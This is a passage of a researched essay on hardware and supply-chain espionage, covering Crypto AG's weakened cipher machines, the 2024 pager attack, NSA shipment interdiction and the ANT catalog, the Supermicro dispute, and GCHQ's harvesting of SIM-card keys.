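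The affair ended the partnership. The Germans feared the scandal that exposure would cause in Europe, disliked spying on allies and did not want to put new money into a failing company. The CIA bought their half for about $17 million and became the sole owner on 30 June 1994. According to one German officer, the Americans then changed some of the ciphers so that the BND could no longer read them.

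### Why customers stayed

At least half a dozen countries, including Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia, Italy and Saudi Arabia, cancelled or suspended contracts in the years after Bühler went public. Most customer countries did not, although several had found flaws in their own machines long before.

One reason is that the company always had an innocent explanation and a repair. After the Falklands War, Argentina was convinced that its Crypto AG equipment had compromised its communications. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated voice scrambler, which really was insecure. He assured the Argentines that their main cipher machines were unbreakable, and they kept buying. Customers who demanded something better usually received a new cipher that was harder for outsiders to break but still readable to the NSA. Such repairs even strengthened trust, because customers saw the company take their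 complaints seriously.

Customers also had trouble finding a safer supplier. Crypto AG had 80 to 90 percent of the world market at its height, by Crypto Museum's account, and Western intelligence services owned or influenced most of its competitors. When Egypt finally switched to an Austrian firm, it chose one that the BND controlled, although it is unclear how far that control reached into the firm's machines. Chile threatened to buy from an American company called Datotek, but Widman could be sure that Datotek would not get an export licence, and told the Chileans so, because the NSA had a say in the decision. Gretag was a real alternative, so Crypto AG cut its own prices and spread rumours about Gretag's products. Crypto AG's representatives also used bribery, and one executive travelled to Saudi Arabia with ten Rolex watches in his luggage.

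When the Argentine navy found a flaw in its HC-500 machines in 1979, it accepted a repair but mainly wanted to use the flaw against neighbouring countries, and asked Crypto AG not to warn them. The Argentines had realised that anyone who discovers how a weakened cipher works can exploit it, not only its designers. Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Sweden also read messages from Crypto AG machines through a secret alliance with West Germany called Maximator.

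The number of other customers also reassured buyers. Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur who bought the company's international business in 2018, had heard the accusations but regarded them as rumours because he assumed that so many governments must have tested the machines thoroughly. Each of those governments could have assumed the same about the others.

By then the business was far less useful as a source of intelligence. Customers could get strong encryption in ordinary software, much of it based on published standards that many outside experts could examine, though an agency might still try to weaken them. The owners sold the headquarters in 2017 and most of the remaining business in 2018, for an estimated $50 million to $70 million in total. Managers took over the Swiss part, and Linde bought the foreign part and the Crypto name. He says he first learned who the previous owners were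 from reporters. After the exposure in February 2020, the Swiss government blocked his exports, and within months his company announced it would lay off 83 of its 85 employees.

### What Swiss intelligence knew

The best independent evidence is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. The committee questioned 32 current and former officials and used Swiss intelligence files from a former command bunker. It also obtained the CIA history and judged it authentic, though often imprecise and sometimes wrong about Switzerland.

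The committee found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. The service let this continue and collected technical details so that it could read the messages itself. After 2001 it did so with American consent. Only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew at any given time, and no defence minister heard of it until 2019. The committee considered the cooperation lawful but concluded that Switzerland shared responsibility for the company's actions and that the ministers should have known.

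Meanwhile, other Swiss officials were investigating. Frutiger had told the federal police in 1977 that German and American intelligence owned the company and ordered it to weaken machines for export. The army's signals office set out to test one, but took until 1982 to get a suitable machine from a neighbouring country. A year later it reported that it could neither prove nor rule out manipulation, although the circuit did not match the description in the user manual. Since government specialists could not settle the question even with an insider's account of what to look for, an ordinary customer probably had little chance.

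The police investigated again after Bühler's return and questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two could describe manipulated machines, and the police traced the ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital. The Swiss foreign intelligence service, which already knew who owned the company, told the police that it had no sign of foreign intelligence services behind it.

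All checks indicated that Crypto AG had never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, but another Swiss manufacturer had. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates and supplements the committee's findings, relies on Swiss broadcasting reports to identify that manufacturer as Omnisec, whose customers included the Swiss intelligence services and the bank UBS.

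The committee concluded that a government can rely only on cipher machines from domestic suppliers, and only if its own experts can check them. Chinese officials who distrust American AI chips could draw the same conclusion. The Omnisec case shows that a domestic supplier is not enough, since Omnisec was a Swiss company that also developed its products for the Swiss market. Swiss experts eventually found the weakness because they could examine the machines and knew how others broke such ciphers.

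In its reply, *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), the Swiss government (Bundesrat) agreed that the intelligence service should have informed ministers, but denied that the government had misjudged the affair's political importance once it knew. Federal police had seized nearly 400 devices from the company's successors. Prosecutors assumed that exported machines had contained weaknesses, but closed the criminal case because they considered the intelligence cooperation to have been legal since 2002. The government also noted that hardly any foreign state had complained.

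### The exploding pagers of 2024

Israel used the position of a supplier to attack Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had bought for its members exploded in Lebanon and Syria, and hand-held radios exploded the next day. Lebanese authorities counted dozens of dead, including children, and about 3,000 injured. In November, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office confirmed that he had approved the pager attack.

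The pagers carried the brand name of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese manufacturer, which said that BAC Consulting, a company in Budapest, had made them under licence. The Hungarian government replied that BAC was only a trading intermediary and had no factory in Hungary. In December 2024 two former officers of the Israeli intelligence service Mossad, in disguise, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that Mossad had built explosives into the pagers and sold them through front companies without Gold Apollo's knowledge. Netanyahu's confirmation did not cover these details.

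Like Crypto AG's customers, Hezbollah chose the equipment and paid for it, so nobody had to intercept a delivery. But Israel wanted to kill and injure the people who carried the pagers, and it could do this only once, because the explosions revealed the tampering. The CIA wanted the company's customers to keep using their machines for as long as possible, so it had to be careful even about acting on what it read.

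## The NSA's intercepted shipments and the leaked ANT catalog

The CIA owned Crypto AG, so it could weaken the company's machines before they left the factory. Foreign governments later came to rely on routers and servers made by companies the CIA did not own. The NSA got into some of that equipment by supply-chain interdiction, the method the Soviets probably used on the embassy typewriters.

The best evidence is *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets*, a 2010 article from the NSA's internal newsletter. (SIGINT, or signals intelligence, is the interception of communications.) The journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in 2014 from the files of Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The German news magazine Der Spiegel published a fuller version in January 2015.

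### How the NSA altered a shipment

The article is by the head of a branch of Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA unit that breaks into foreign networks. According to the article, the Americans intercept shipments of servers or routers bound for a target and take them to a secret location, where TAO staff open the packages and install beacons in the devices. A beacon is an implant that later contacts the NSA over the internet, after which operators can use the device to explore the surrounding network. The staff then repack the devices and send them on to their original destination.

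One of the article's two photographs shows people opening a package, and the other shows a "load station" installing a beacon. According to CIO's *To avoid NSA, Cisco gear gets delivered to strange addresses* (2015), a box in the pictures bears the name of Cisco, the American company that leads the world market in network equipment. The article's author credits other intelligence agencies with helping, but does not say who stops the shipments or whether the couriers know.

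Collecting data from a beacon is easier than from a typewriter bug. The Soviets needed a listening post near the embassy, but a beacon in a telephone company's router can reach the NSA from anywhere because the router is already connected to the internet.

The author calls these interceptions "some of the most productive operations in TAO" because they give the agency access to networks that are hard to penetrate. The author belonged to TAO and was writing for colleagues, so this is partly advertising, and the article does not say how many shipments the office altered or how many beacons never called back. *Everybody Does It*, an Intercept article based on Snowden's files, quotes an earlier TAO presentation, from 2007, as crediting covert hacking, over a network "or by physical interdiction", with some of the agencies' most significant successes. The presentation does not separate the two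 methods, so it does not show how much interdiction contributed.

### Syria's telephone company

In one example from the newsletter, the NSA knew that the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, the state telephone company, had ordered devices for its internet backbone, the main links that carry the country's traffic. The agency intercepted the devices and installed beacons in them. After several months, one of the beacons called back.

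When operators used that device to survey the network, they found that Syria's mobile phone network ran over the same backbone. The NSA had never broken into the mobile network before, and the author called the new access "a real coup". The agency could now automatically copy call records, billing data that show who called whom and where they were. It later obtained records from other mobile networks in the region and broke into a telephone switch that gave it the content of calls.

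The NSA had therefore altered the equipment without knowing its full value. The Soviets had a similar problem with the typewriters, since they could not choose which office would get a bugged machine. In Syria the uncertainty worked in the NSA's favour, but a newsletter author looking for a good story would be unlikely to choose a case in which the router ended up in a storeroom. The author does not explain the long wait. The company may have been slow to install the equipment, or the NSA may have set the beacon to delay transmitting. An agency that needs information by a particular date could not rely on this method.

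The Intercept describes a second success, reported in a 2013 NSA management review. The target was a network for classified phone calls over the internet. The network's owner had ordered equipment from a manufacturer in China, and the NSA intercepted it at an overseas location and added beacons.

To intercept a shipment, an agency has to know what the target has ordered, from whom, and how it will travel. In the same review, NSA staff wrote that they had worked out the target's purchasing method in detail and were now well placed for "future opportunities". This research made the next interception easier, provided the target kept buying in the same way.

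The NSA also needed people near the shipments. A 2011 presentation on the Special Collection Service, a joint NSA and CIA programme, mentioned supply-chain "opportunities" at its 80 sites in American diplomatic buildings. Few countries have so many posts abroad, but an agency can also supply the equipment itself. According to an internal American intelligence wiki quoted by The Intercept, French intelligence began delivering computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services in 2002 and by 2004 could read everything they processed. The wiki attributes this claim to a cooperative source with only indirect access, so the evidence is weaker than the NSA's accounts of its own work.

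### What the catalog offered

In December 2013, before the newsletter became public, Der Spiegel published 49 pages of an NSA catalog of implants and other spying equipment. The pages date from 2008 and 2009 and describe products that a division called ANT made for TAO. *Catalog Advertises NSA Toolbox* (Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, 2013) compares the document to a mail-order catalog for other NSA employees. Prices ran from nothing to $250,000. A monitor cable that let the NSA see the screen cost $30, and USB plugs with a hidden radio came in packs of 50 for over $1 million. Many of the software tools were free, presumably because copying them cost nothing.

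Pages of the NSA's catalog, *ANT Product Data* (2008), normally end with a line on the product's status. These lines show that the NSA had used some products widely and had not finished building others.

| Kind of product | Makers or types listed | Purpose | Status in 2008–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | Cisco, Juniper, Huawei | Lasting access to a protected network | In use for all three makers, "widely" for Cisco |
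| Routers | Huawei, Juniper | Control of the router, or lasting access to it | Some ready for use, others in development |
| Servers | Dell, HP | Restoring spyware after someone removes it | Dell "released / deployed", HP ready for delivery |
| Hard drives | Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor, Samsung | Restoring spyware after someone removes it | "Released / deployed" |
| Phones and SIM cards | iPhone, Windows phones, SIM cards | Copying contacts, messages or location | iPhone and Windows tools in development, SIM tools released but not used |
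| USB plugs and network sockets | Standard connectors | Radio link to computers cut off from the internet | Prototypes, or due by May 2009 |
| Cables and keyboards | Standard monitor cables and keyboards | Letting a nearby radar unit pick up the screen or keystrokes | Cable in use, keyboard version unfinished |

Many of the software implants hid in firmware, the low-level software stored on a device's own chips. Firmware runs before the operating system, and an implant there can survive when the owner wipes the disk and reinstalls all other software. Ordinary antivirus software does not detect it.

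### What a listing proves

A page marked "deployed" is good evidence that the NSA had used the product against somebody, but it does not show who or how many the targets were. A page marked "in development" shows only what the agency wanted to build. The iPhone tool attracted much attention, but it was unfinished in October 2008, and the NSA planned at first to install it only by getting close to the phone.

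A listing also does not show that the NSA altered the product in transit, because the agency could install many of the tools over the internet. The page for the HP server describes installation by interdiction, because the tool worked with extra hardware inside the machine. The NSA could use either method for the Dell servers. According to the catalog, a "non-technical operator" could do the job during an interdiction, so it required little skill, as with the typewriter bugs.

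Each firmware tool in the catalog worked only on certain models and software versions, although Appelbaum and colleagues write that ANT seemed to have a key for nearly every lock. The main Juniper tool checked at every start whether it recognised the firewall's operating system. If it did not, the firewall started normally without the implants. A customer could therefore have unknowingly shut the NSA out by installing a new version. Some of the other tools had a fallback, a simpler back door through which operators could regain full access later.

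Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. Bruce Schneier, an American security expert who published a catalog item a day on his blog, does not believe it was Snowden (Schneier 2015, *Entries Tagged "implants"*). In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools whose names matched some of those in the catalog, and the security researcher Matt Suiche took this as a sign that the tools were genuine. Matching names alone are weak evidence, since a forger could have copied them from Der Spiegel. But the NSA never disowned the catalog, and the technical findings about hard drives described below fit it well.

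The catalog was already old when it appeared. Some of the servers in it were no longer on sale, and Schneier pointed out that the NSA had since had about six years to improve its tools. American Megatrends and Phoenix Technologies, which supply the firmware that starts many computers, told The Intercept that protections had also advanced greatly since the period the leaked documents cover. If a device checks the vendor's signature before running firmware, an agency that wants to alter the firmware needs either a flaw in the check or the vendor's signing key. The check would not stop an agency from soldering an extra component to the board.

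### Kaspersky's evidence from infected computers

In February 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky published evidence from spyware it had found on customers' computers, rather than from an agency's leaked internal documents. Its *Equation Group* (2015) attributes the spyware to a single group that had been active for almost two decades and had infected thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of victims in more than 30 countries. The victims included governments, telephone companies, nuclear researchers and companies developing encryption.

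Kaspersky recovered two modules that could rewrite the firmware of hard drives from more than a dozen brands. Spyware in the firmware could reinstall itself after the owner erased the disk, and could store stolen data in a hidden area. The owner had almost no way to detect it. Kaspersky's research director, Costin Raiu, said that "we are practically blind", because most hard drives accept commands to write new firmware but have no command to read it back.

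The catalog had offered the same ability years earlier for drives from four makers. Three of them, Western Digital, Seagate and Maxtor, are also among the brands that Kaspersky's researchers list on their site Securelist. The module they describe dates from June 2010, about two years after the catalog page, which suggests the developers kept extending the tool to more brands.

Kaspersky did not say that the group was the NSA. Schneier called the group "almost certainly the NSA", citing code names in the NSA's style and a Reuters report in which a former NSA employee confirmed Kaspersky's analysis. Kaspersky published digital fingerprints of the files so that other researchers could look for the same spyware and examine it themselves. Readers might suspect Kaspersky of wanting to embarrass the NSA, because the US government later banned its software from government computers over suspected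 ties to the Russian state, which the company denies.

The findings are strong evidence that someone used firmware implants like the catalog's, but they are weaker evidence of interdiction. The group infected most of its victims through websites, USB sticks and other ordinary routes. Kaspersky found one clear case involving the post, which followed a scientific conference in Houston in 2009. The organisers sent participants a CD of photographs, and some of the discs installed spyware while the slideshow played. Kaspersky concluded that somebody had intercepted the discs and replaced them with infected ones, though it did not know how. The discs could also have been infected before they were posted, for example where they were copied.

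In September 2015 the security company FireEye reported finding 14 Cisco routers with modified firmware in Ukraine, the Philippines, Mexico and India. Schneier guessed that the NSA was responsible, partly because none of these countries belongs to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States and its closest partners. That is weak evidence, and he cites nothing that links the routers to an intercepted shipment. The public evidence for the interception of network equipment still comes mainly from the NSA's own documents.

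### Cisco's decoy addresses

Der Spiegel found no sign that the companies in the catalog had helped the NSA or known about its tools. Cisco, Juniper, Huawei and Western Digital denied knowing of such modifications. Dell's security chief wrote that the company did not work with any government to make its products vulnerable, according to SecurityWeek. These denials are believable because an agency that can open a box in transit does not need the manufacturer's help, but customers have no easy way to tell whether a vendor cooperated.

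The photographs of the Cisco box became public in May 2014. Within days, Cisco's general counsel, Mark Chandler, argued in *Internet Security Necessary for Global Technology Economy* (2014) that Cisco obeyed American export laws and that the government should in return not interfere with lawful deliveries. Two days later Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama asking for "rules of the road". Scuiletti (2014), in *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance*, quotes him as saying, "We simply cannot operate this way." Chambers warned that the allegations, if true, would hurt sales of American network technology worldwide.

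In March 2015 Cisco's security chief, John Stewart, said the company had begun sending equipment for its most worried customers to addresses unconnected to them. If the NSA picks out boxes by the name or address on the label, it will miss these. Stewart argued in The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015) that the agency would then have to alter every shipment, which would take far more work and carry a greater risk of discovery.

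A decoy address fails if the agency learns about the order in some other way, such as by reading the customer's email, breaking into the distributor's computers or recruiting someone who knows the real destination. The NSA's 2013 review shows that its staff studied how targets bought their hardware, not only where it was shipped. Someone also has to carry the equipment from the decoy address to the customer, which gives the agency another chance to intercept it. A decoy is therefore most useful against an agency that still knows little about the customer.

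Some customers collected their equipment from a distributor in person. This avoids the courier on the last stretch, but the equipment can still be intercepted between the factory and the distributor. It may still be the better precaution, because the distributor need not know in advance which of several identical boxes a customer will take. Both methods take far less work than the months the NSA spent protecting its shipment to Moscow in 1984, but they are also far less thorough. Stewart said there would always be "inherent risk" and that a patient, capable team would probably succeed at least once.

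Cisco had also searched its routers for added chips and found none. Asked whether the company had ever identified strange hardware in its products, Stewart replied that it could not, because only the NSA would know for sure what to look for, CIO reported. His answer is a little surprising, since Cisco could compare a suspect router with its own designs, much as the NSA compared typewriters with a known standard. But Cisco would need to have the right router, and customers who do not suspect anything have no reason to send their equipment back. An X-ray would also miss a firmware implant.

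Control over a shipment can also help enforce the law. For example, American authorities reportedly hid trackers in shipments of AI chips to catch smugglers.

### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had run a much larger operation, adding tiny chips to server motherboards at factories in China. The boards, from the American server company Supermicro, had allegedly reached more than 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon. According to the report, the chips worked through the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the board that lets administrators control a server remotely.

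Bloomberg relied on 17 anonymous sources, including six current and former senior national security officials. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in unusually direct terms. Supermicro said that an outside audit had found no malicious chips. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Two of the few people Bloomberg quoted by name said they were sceptical of its conclusions. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, which it said drew on more than 100 interviews. It then published a second article about an implant in a Supermicro server at an American telecommunications company. Bloomberg did not produce an altered board that outsiders could examine for either article.

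Seventeen sources are a lot, but readers cannot judge how many had seen the evidence and how many had heard the same account from someone else. In the typewriter case, by contrast, the NSA had the bugs in its laboratory. The denials deserve more weight than the story until someone presents a tampered board.

The specialists who doubted the report still thought the attack was possible. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher in Berkeley, told The Intercept that the attack would have worked as described, although he considered the story false. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the story plausible but poorly supported. She added that altering a product during design or manufacture is "highly risky for the attacker" and that spies usually have safer alternatives.

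Part of that risk comes from the number of people who might find the implant, as with the NSA's "blind attacks". Factory workers and quality inspectors may notice it, and the buyers of a whole production run include companies that have good laboratories but no value as targets. One discovery would lead every other buyer to check, whereas a single altered router, if found, might look like an isolated case.

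China's government has influence over factories on its own territory but cannot easily intercept a parcel travelling between two American cities. Altering boards at the factory might therefore be more practical for China despite the risk, especially if a factory builds some boards for a single customer and can alter only those. Decoy addresses would not protect that customer, because the boards would be altered before they were shipped.

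American intelligence agencies were unsure how common such attacks were. In a classified 2009 assessment, they judged that China was "probably" conducting supply-chain operations, but called them difficult and expensive and admitted that they could not reliably detect them. Victims were also reluctant to report them. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that none took place. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security specialist and one of the sceptical sources in the Bloomberg story, told The Intercept that only destructive testing against a known good example could show that a server had not been tampered with, and that defining such an example was "difficult to impossible".

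Weaver proposed relying on fewer parts instead of inspecting them all. The US government would buy computers in which only the central processor had to be trustworthy, and would require American companies to make that processor in the United States. Factories in China could still make the motherboard, because a malicious chip on it could not subvert the system. He said the iPhone and some Intel processors already worked this way. Against such a computer, an agency would gain less from altering the board and more from stealing the keys the processor relies on.

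## Gemalto: SIM-card keys taken on their way to phone companies

On 19 February 2015, The Intercept (2015) reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that American and British spies had broken into Gemalto and stolen keys that protect mobile phone calls. Gemalto, a French-Dutch company, was the world's largest maker of SIM cards, the small chips that identify a phone to its network. It made about 2 billion of them a year, and news outlets soon ran headlines about access to billions of phones.

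The headlines conflated two operations by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In early 2010, GCHQ collected keys from emails and file transfers between many companies. It also broke into computers at Gemalto, apparently later, but no published document links a particular batch of keys to that break-in.

### Why a copy of the key leaves the factory

Every SIM card holds a secret 128-bit device key called the Ki, and the phone company keeps a copy in a database. Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *On cellular encryption* (Cryptography Engineering, 2013) that the card is a tamper-resistant chip.

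When a phone connects, the network sends the card a random number. The card combines this with the Ki to calculate a response, and the phone company does the same calculation with its own copy. If the results match, the company knows that the card is genuine. Both sides also calculate a temporary session key, which encrypts the call:

session key = f(Ki, random number)

*NSA and GCHQ stealing SIM card keys* (2015), an article on the Electrospaces blog, points out that the network sends the random number over the air unencrypted. Anyone recording the call can record that number too. An eavesdropper who also has the Ki and knows the function f can calculate the session key and decrypt the call without breaking the cipher.

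The stolen keys can also decrypt old recordings. The Register's *Did NSA, GCHQ steal the secret key in YOUR phone SIM?* (2015) quotes Green explaining that mobile networks lack forward secrecy, a property that keeps past messages safe if someone later steals the long-term key.

The phone company needs a copy of the Ki because the system uses symmetric keys. It usually buys its cards from a supplier such as Gemalto, which personalises them, writing a Ki to each card, and sends the phone company a file with the keys for the whole batch. In 2011, according to The Intercept, one shipment from Gemalto's plant in Mexico to Deutsche Telekom contained 450,000 cards. The key file for such a batch could travel separately from the cards, by courier, email or FTP, an old method of sending files over the internet. A thief could get all the keys in the batch by copying this file, without handling the cards.

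SIM cards were meant to ensure that the right customer paid for a call. Green doubted that phone companies treated the keys as essential secrets, since they probably cared mainly about fraud.

### GCHQ's trial in early 2010

The best evidence is *PCS Harvesting at Scale*, an internal GCHQ report dated 27 April 2010. GCHQ analysts were already collecting SIM-card keys (Kis) from intercepted messages between phone companies and the centres that personalised their SIM cards. The companies often sent the keys with simple encryption that GCHQ could break, and occasionally with none.

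The report describes an attempt to automate this work. Software searched the agency's stored intercepts for Kis paired with the number that identifies each card, because a key is of little use unless you know which card it belongs to. GCHQ ran the software on intercepts from six two-week periods.

| Two weeks ending | Email addresses found | Intercepted items with keys | Keys matched to a card |
|---|---|---|---|
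| 14 January 2010 | 130 | 18 | 7,802 |
| 28 January | 4 | 39 | 8,960 |
| 11 February | 18 | 42 | 1,809 |
| 25 February | 4 | 50 | 2,348 |
| 11 March | 6 | 3 | 84,937 |
| 25 March | 9 | 8 | 473 |

The total is 106,329 keys. The Intercept writes that the spies accessed the emails of 130 people in the first period and obtained 85,000 keys in the fifth by mining six addresses. According to the GCHQ report, however, the software found these addresses in messages containing keys. GCHQ therefore did not necessarily read 130 mailboxes, although it did collect the messages by watching people or companies it had already chosen as targets.

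GCHQ then used the addresses to find new targets. It compiled a list of 154 addresses and scored each by how often it appeared alongside keys. The highest score went to an address the agency had not known about, at the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. GCHQ was interested in the people on the list because of the files they handled at work.

Nearly all the keys from the fifth period came from one Somali phone company, to which an appendix to the report attributes 84,874. The software found all of that period's keys in only three intercepted items. The Intercept's "nearly 100,000" Somali keys from March 2010 are almost certainly the same batch. Excluding that batch, the trial produced about 21,000 keys, most of them from two Afghan networks.

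Somali phone companies were not on GCHQ's list of interest, so analysts searching by hand would probably have missed the batch. GCHQ passed it to the NSA.

The Intercept adds that GCHQ had compiled 300,000 Somali keys by June. A GCHQ slide, *CCNE Successes January 10 March 10 Trial*, lists that figure among the trial's "big finds". The April report covers the same months, but its total is less than a third as large. GCHQ may have found more keys afterwards, or the slide's figure may measure something else, such as several keys per card. The lower figure is safer to cite because the report breaks it down by network.

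Some of the 106,329 keys may not have been usable immediately because, according to the report, a Ki could still be encrypted when the software found it. But the software also missed many messages containing keys. In a two-week comparison in the spring, analysts searching by hand found 14 messages with keys for one Afghan network. The software found only three of these, plus nine that the analysts had missed.

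GCHQ also had sources that yielded more keys than intercepted email. Partners gave it large batches, and the report says it could often use a few keys as "seeds" to generate many more. The report does not explain how, but presumably some suppliers produced their keys by a predictable method instead of at random. The Intercept wrote that the agencies harvested millions of keys in these three months. This probably refers to the total from all sources, which the report charts on a scale that runs to ten million.

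### The claim to have Gemalto's "entire network"

The evidence that GCHQ broke into Gemalto comes from a single slide. GCHQ's *CNE access to core mobile networks* states that the agency had "successfully implanted several machines and believe we have their entire network". (CNE, or computer network exploitation, is the agency's term for hacking.) It also says the team that collected Kis was "working the data".

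A Canadian university's archive of the Snowden documents dates the GCHQ slide to 2011. If that date is right, the keys from the 2010 trial cannot have come from the access described in the slide. The trial report also does not mention a break-in at Gemalto.

The slide does not show whether GCHQ found any keys, or how many. The choice of team suggests that GCHQ hoped to find some. "Believe" is also a cautious word for a presentation about successes, and an intruder who controlled a few office computers could easily misjudge how much of a large company's network they had reached.

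According to a page from GCHQ's internal wiki, *DAPINO GAMMA CNE Presence Wiki*, the hackers wanted to get into Gemalto's French headquarters to reach "core data repositories", and to find a way into one or more personalisation centres, for example in Poland. When the page was written, GCHQ had either not reached these places or wanted another way in.

The page also lists starting work on Giesecke & Devrient, a German competitor. This fits Schneier's view in *NSA/GCHQ Hacks SIM Card Database and Steals Billions of Keys* (2015) that the agencies were very unlikely to have attacked only one firm.

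### Gemalto's reply

Gemalto had not known of the operation. On the day of the report, one of its executives said the security team had looked for traces and found none. Six days later, Gemalto (2015) announced that an operation by the NSA and GCHQ had "probably happened" but could not have led to a massive theft of keys.

Gemalto found two serious incidents in its records. In June 2010, somebody tried to spy on the office network of a French site. The following month, somebody sent one of its customers emails that appeared to come from Gemalto and carried malicious attachments. Around the same time, the company detected attempts to get into the computers of employees who dealt with customers.

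Gemalto said these intrusions reached only its office networks, which did not store SIM keys. It said the networks that stored the keys were separate and had no outside connection, and that it had detected no breach there. In The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn’t Know What It Doesn’t Know* (2015), several experts said six days was far too short to establish this. Ronald Prins, co-founder of the Dutch security company Fox-IT, said a true forensic investigation of such a complex system was impossible in that time. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union thought Gemalto had merely asked its security staff what attacks they had noticed, which would not reveal a successful attack by a state.

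The experts are right that Gemalto could not rule out a deeper intrusion from five years earlier. Its statement that its networks were separate is more useful, because the company could check its own design in six days. But the keys had to leave the secure network to reach the customer. If an employee ever sent them from an office computer, separating the networks would not have protected them.

Gemalto also said that it had never sold SIM cards to four of the twelve phone companies in the documents, including the Somali one. Nothing in the GCHQ documents contradicts this, and a false statement would have been risky because customers and competitors could have exposed it. If the statement is true, about 80 percent of the keys in the trial came from cards that Gemalto did not make. That is a strong objection to the headlines, but the other eight phone companies may have bought Gemalto's cards.

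Another of Gemalto's arguments rests on a misreading of the trial report. The company wrote that only 38 of 1,719 key exchanges, or 2 percent, came from SIM suppliers, and that GCHQ attributed this to the suppliers' strong encryption. But the numbers are counts of how often email addresses of each kind appeared alongside keys.

| Kind of address | Appearances |
|---|---|
| Equipment makers | 743 |
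| Phone companies | 603 |
| Public email services | 298 |
| SIM suppliers | 38 |
| Other or unknown | 37 |

A message copied to five people at a phone company could add five to that row, no matter how many keys it contained. Some of the public email accounts may have belonged to employees of SIM suppliers. GCHQ wrote only that the low number "could indicate" better encryption. It advised its staff to check whether their list of suppliers to watch was up to date.

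The figures suggest that most of the leaks GCHQ found were at other companies. This helps Gemalto's reputation more than its customers, because an eavesdropper can use a Gemalto card's key just as well if it was copied from a phone company's email as if it was taken from Gemalto.

### Whether 3G and 4G were safe

Gemalto's most contested claim was that stolen keys would expose only 2G networks, the oldest digital ones. The company said that someone with the keys to a 3G or 4G card could not connect to the network and so could not spy on calls.

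However, somebody who has the Ki can eavesdrop on 3G without connecting, because the card also derives the 3G session key from the Ki and a random number that the network sends unencrypted. Green called Gemalto's claim flatly incorrect and told The Intercept that "No encryption mechanism stands up to key theft". He thought stolen keys would matter more for 3G and 4G than for 2G, because 2G's encryption was so weak that agencies could get around it without them.

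Engineers at Ericsson, the Swedish network equipment maker, later worked on the same weakness. *A USIM compatible 5G AKA protocol with perfect forward secrecy* proposes a change that would stop an attacker who has the long-term key from deriving the session key just by listening to the random number. This suggests that the existing protocol does not prevent such an attack.

Gemalto's better argument was that some phone companies used extra protection. A company can choose its own function f, and if it keeps f secret, a thief needs both f and the Ki. But according to Ericsson's *Evolution of cryptographic algorithms*, many companies use Milenage, a published example. Green added that Gemalto could not assume that GCHQ and the NSA were unable to steal any additional keys or work out a secret algorithm. Deutsche Telekom nevertheless responded to the news by changing the algorithms on its Gemalto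 cards, which would at least make an old stolen key harder to use.

The claim is easier to defend as a description of the 2010 trial. Gemalto said that most phone companies in the target countries still used 2G, and the GCHQ report lists collecting 3G keys as future work. That plan also shows that GCHQ expected 3G keys to be worth having.

### How much the agencies could hear

A Ki helps only with calls intercepted by radio, between the phone and the mast. The phone company decrypts each call when it arrives, so an agency that taps the company's cables does not need the key. The Electrospaces article therefore calls the headlines about billions of phones greatly exaggerated. It also notes that nobody can predict who will buy a particular card from a batch of several hundred thousand, which makes the method a poor way to target a particular politician.

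The article concludes that the keys were probably for military operations, where forces intercept large numbers of calls at close range and have many suspects. The trial results support this because they include Afghanistan, Yemen and Somalia, though they also include Iceland, whose appearance surprised GCHQ.

The Intercept emphasizes that antennas on embassy roofs can record the calls of a whole government district without leaving a trace. Soghoian thinks stolen keys work "like a time machine", because they let an agency decrypt calls it recorded before it was interested in the caller. This partly answers the objection that an agency can't predict who will buy a card, since one with recordings and a large store of keys can find out later whose cards the keys match. It would still need keys for a large share of the cards in the city, and the trial's keys covered far fewer.

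Gemalto pointed out that most 2G cards in the target countries were prepaid and lasted only three to six months. A stolen key would therefore soon be useless for new calls, but it would still decrypt calls that had already been recorded.

### Inquiries and lawsuits

The NSA declined to comment. GCHQ would not discuss the operation but said its work was lawful, necessary and proportionate. A Dutch member of parliament put formal questions to the interior minister, and Australia's privacy commissioner opened an investigation. Neither appears to have led to a published finding on whether the agencies took keys from Gemalto. *Annex 7*, part of an official British review of surveillance powers, lists the break-in among the Snowden allegations. It reports what the documents were "said" to show without confirming or rejecting it.

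Gemalto decided not to sue. Its chief executive, Olivier Piou, said that the company's conclusions would be difficult to prove in court and that legal action against a state was slow and expensive. The report had at one point cut Gemalto's market value by $470 million (Mok, 2015, *Gemalto hacking shows that NSA and GCHQ are not shy about targeting*), so the company also had a commercial reason not to pursue the matter.

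The evidence that keys were stolen in transit is strong because it comes from a detailed technical report that GCHQ wrote for its own staff, in which it admits failures and gives figures that can be checked against each other. A break-in at Gemalto is also likely, since the company's own records include attacks consistent with one. There is no comparable evidence that the intruders reached the systems where Gemalto stored its keys.

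### The Pakistani exception

GCHQ's software found almost nothing from Mobilink and Telenor, two Pakistani phone companies that were priority targets. The appendix lists ten keys for PMCL, the company behind Mobilink, and none for Telenor in Pakistan. The report suggests that the companies might have started to send their keys more securely, or that GCHQ might have been watching the wrong people.

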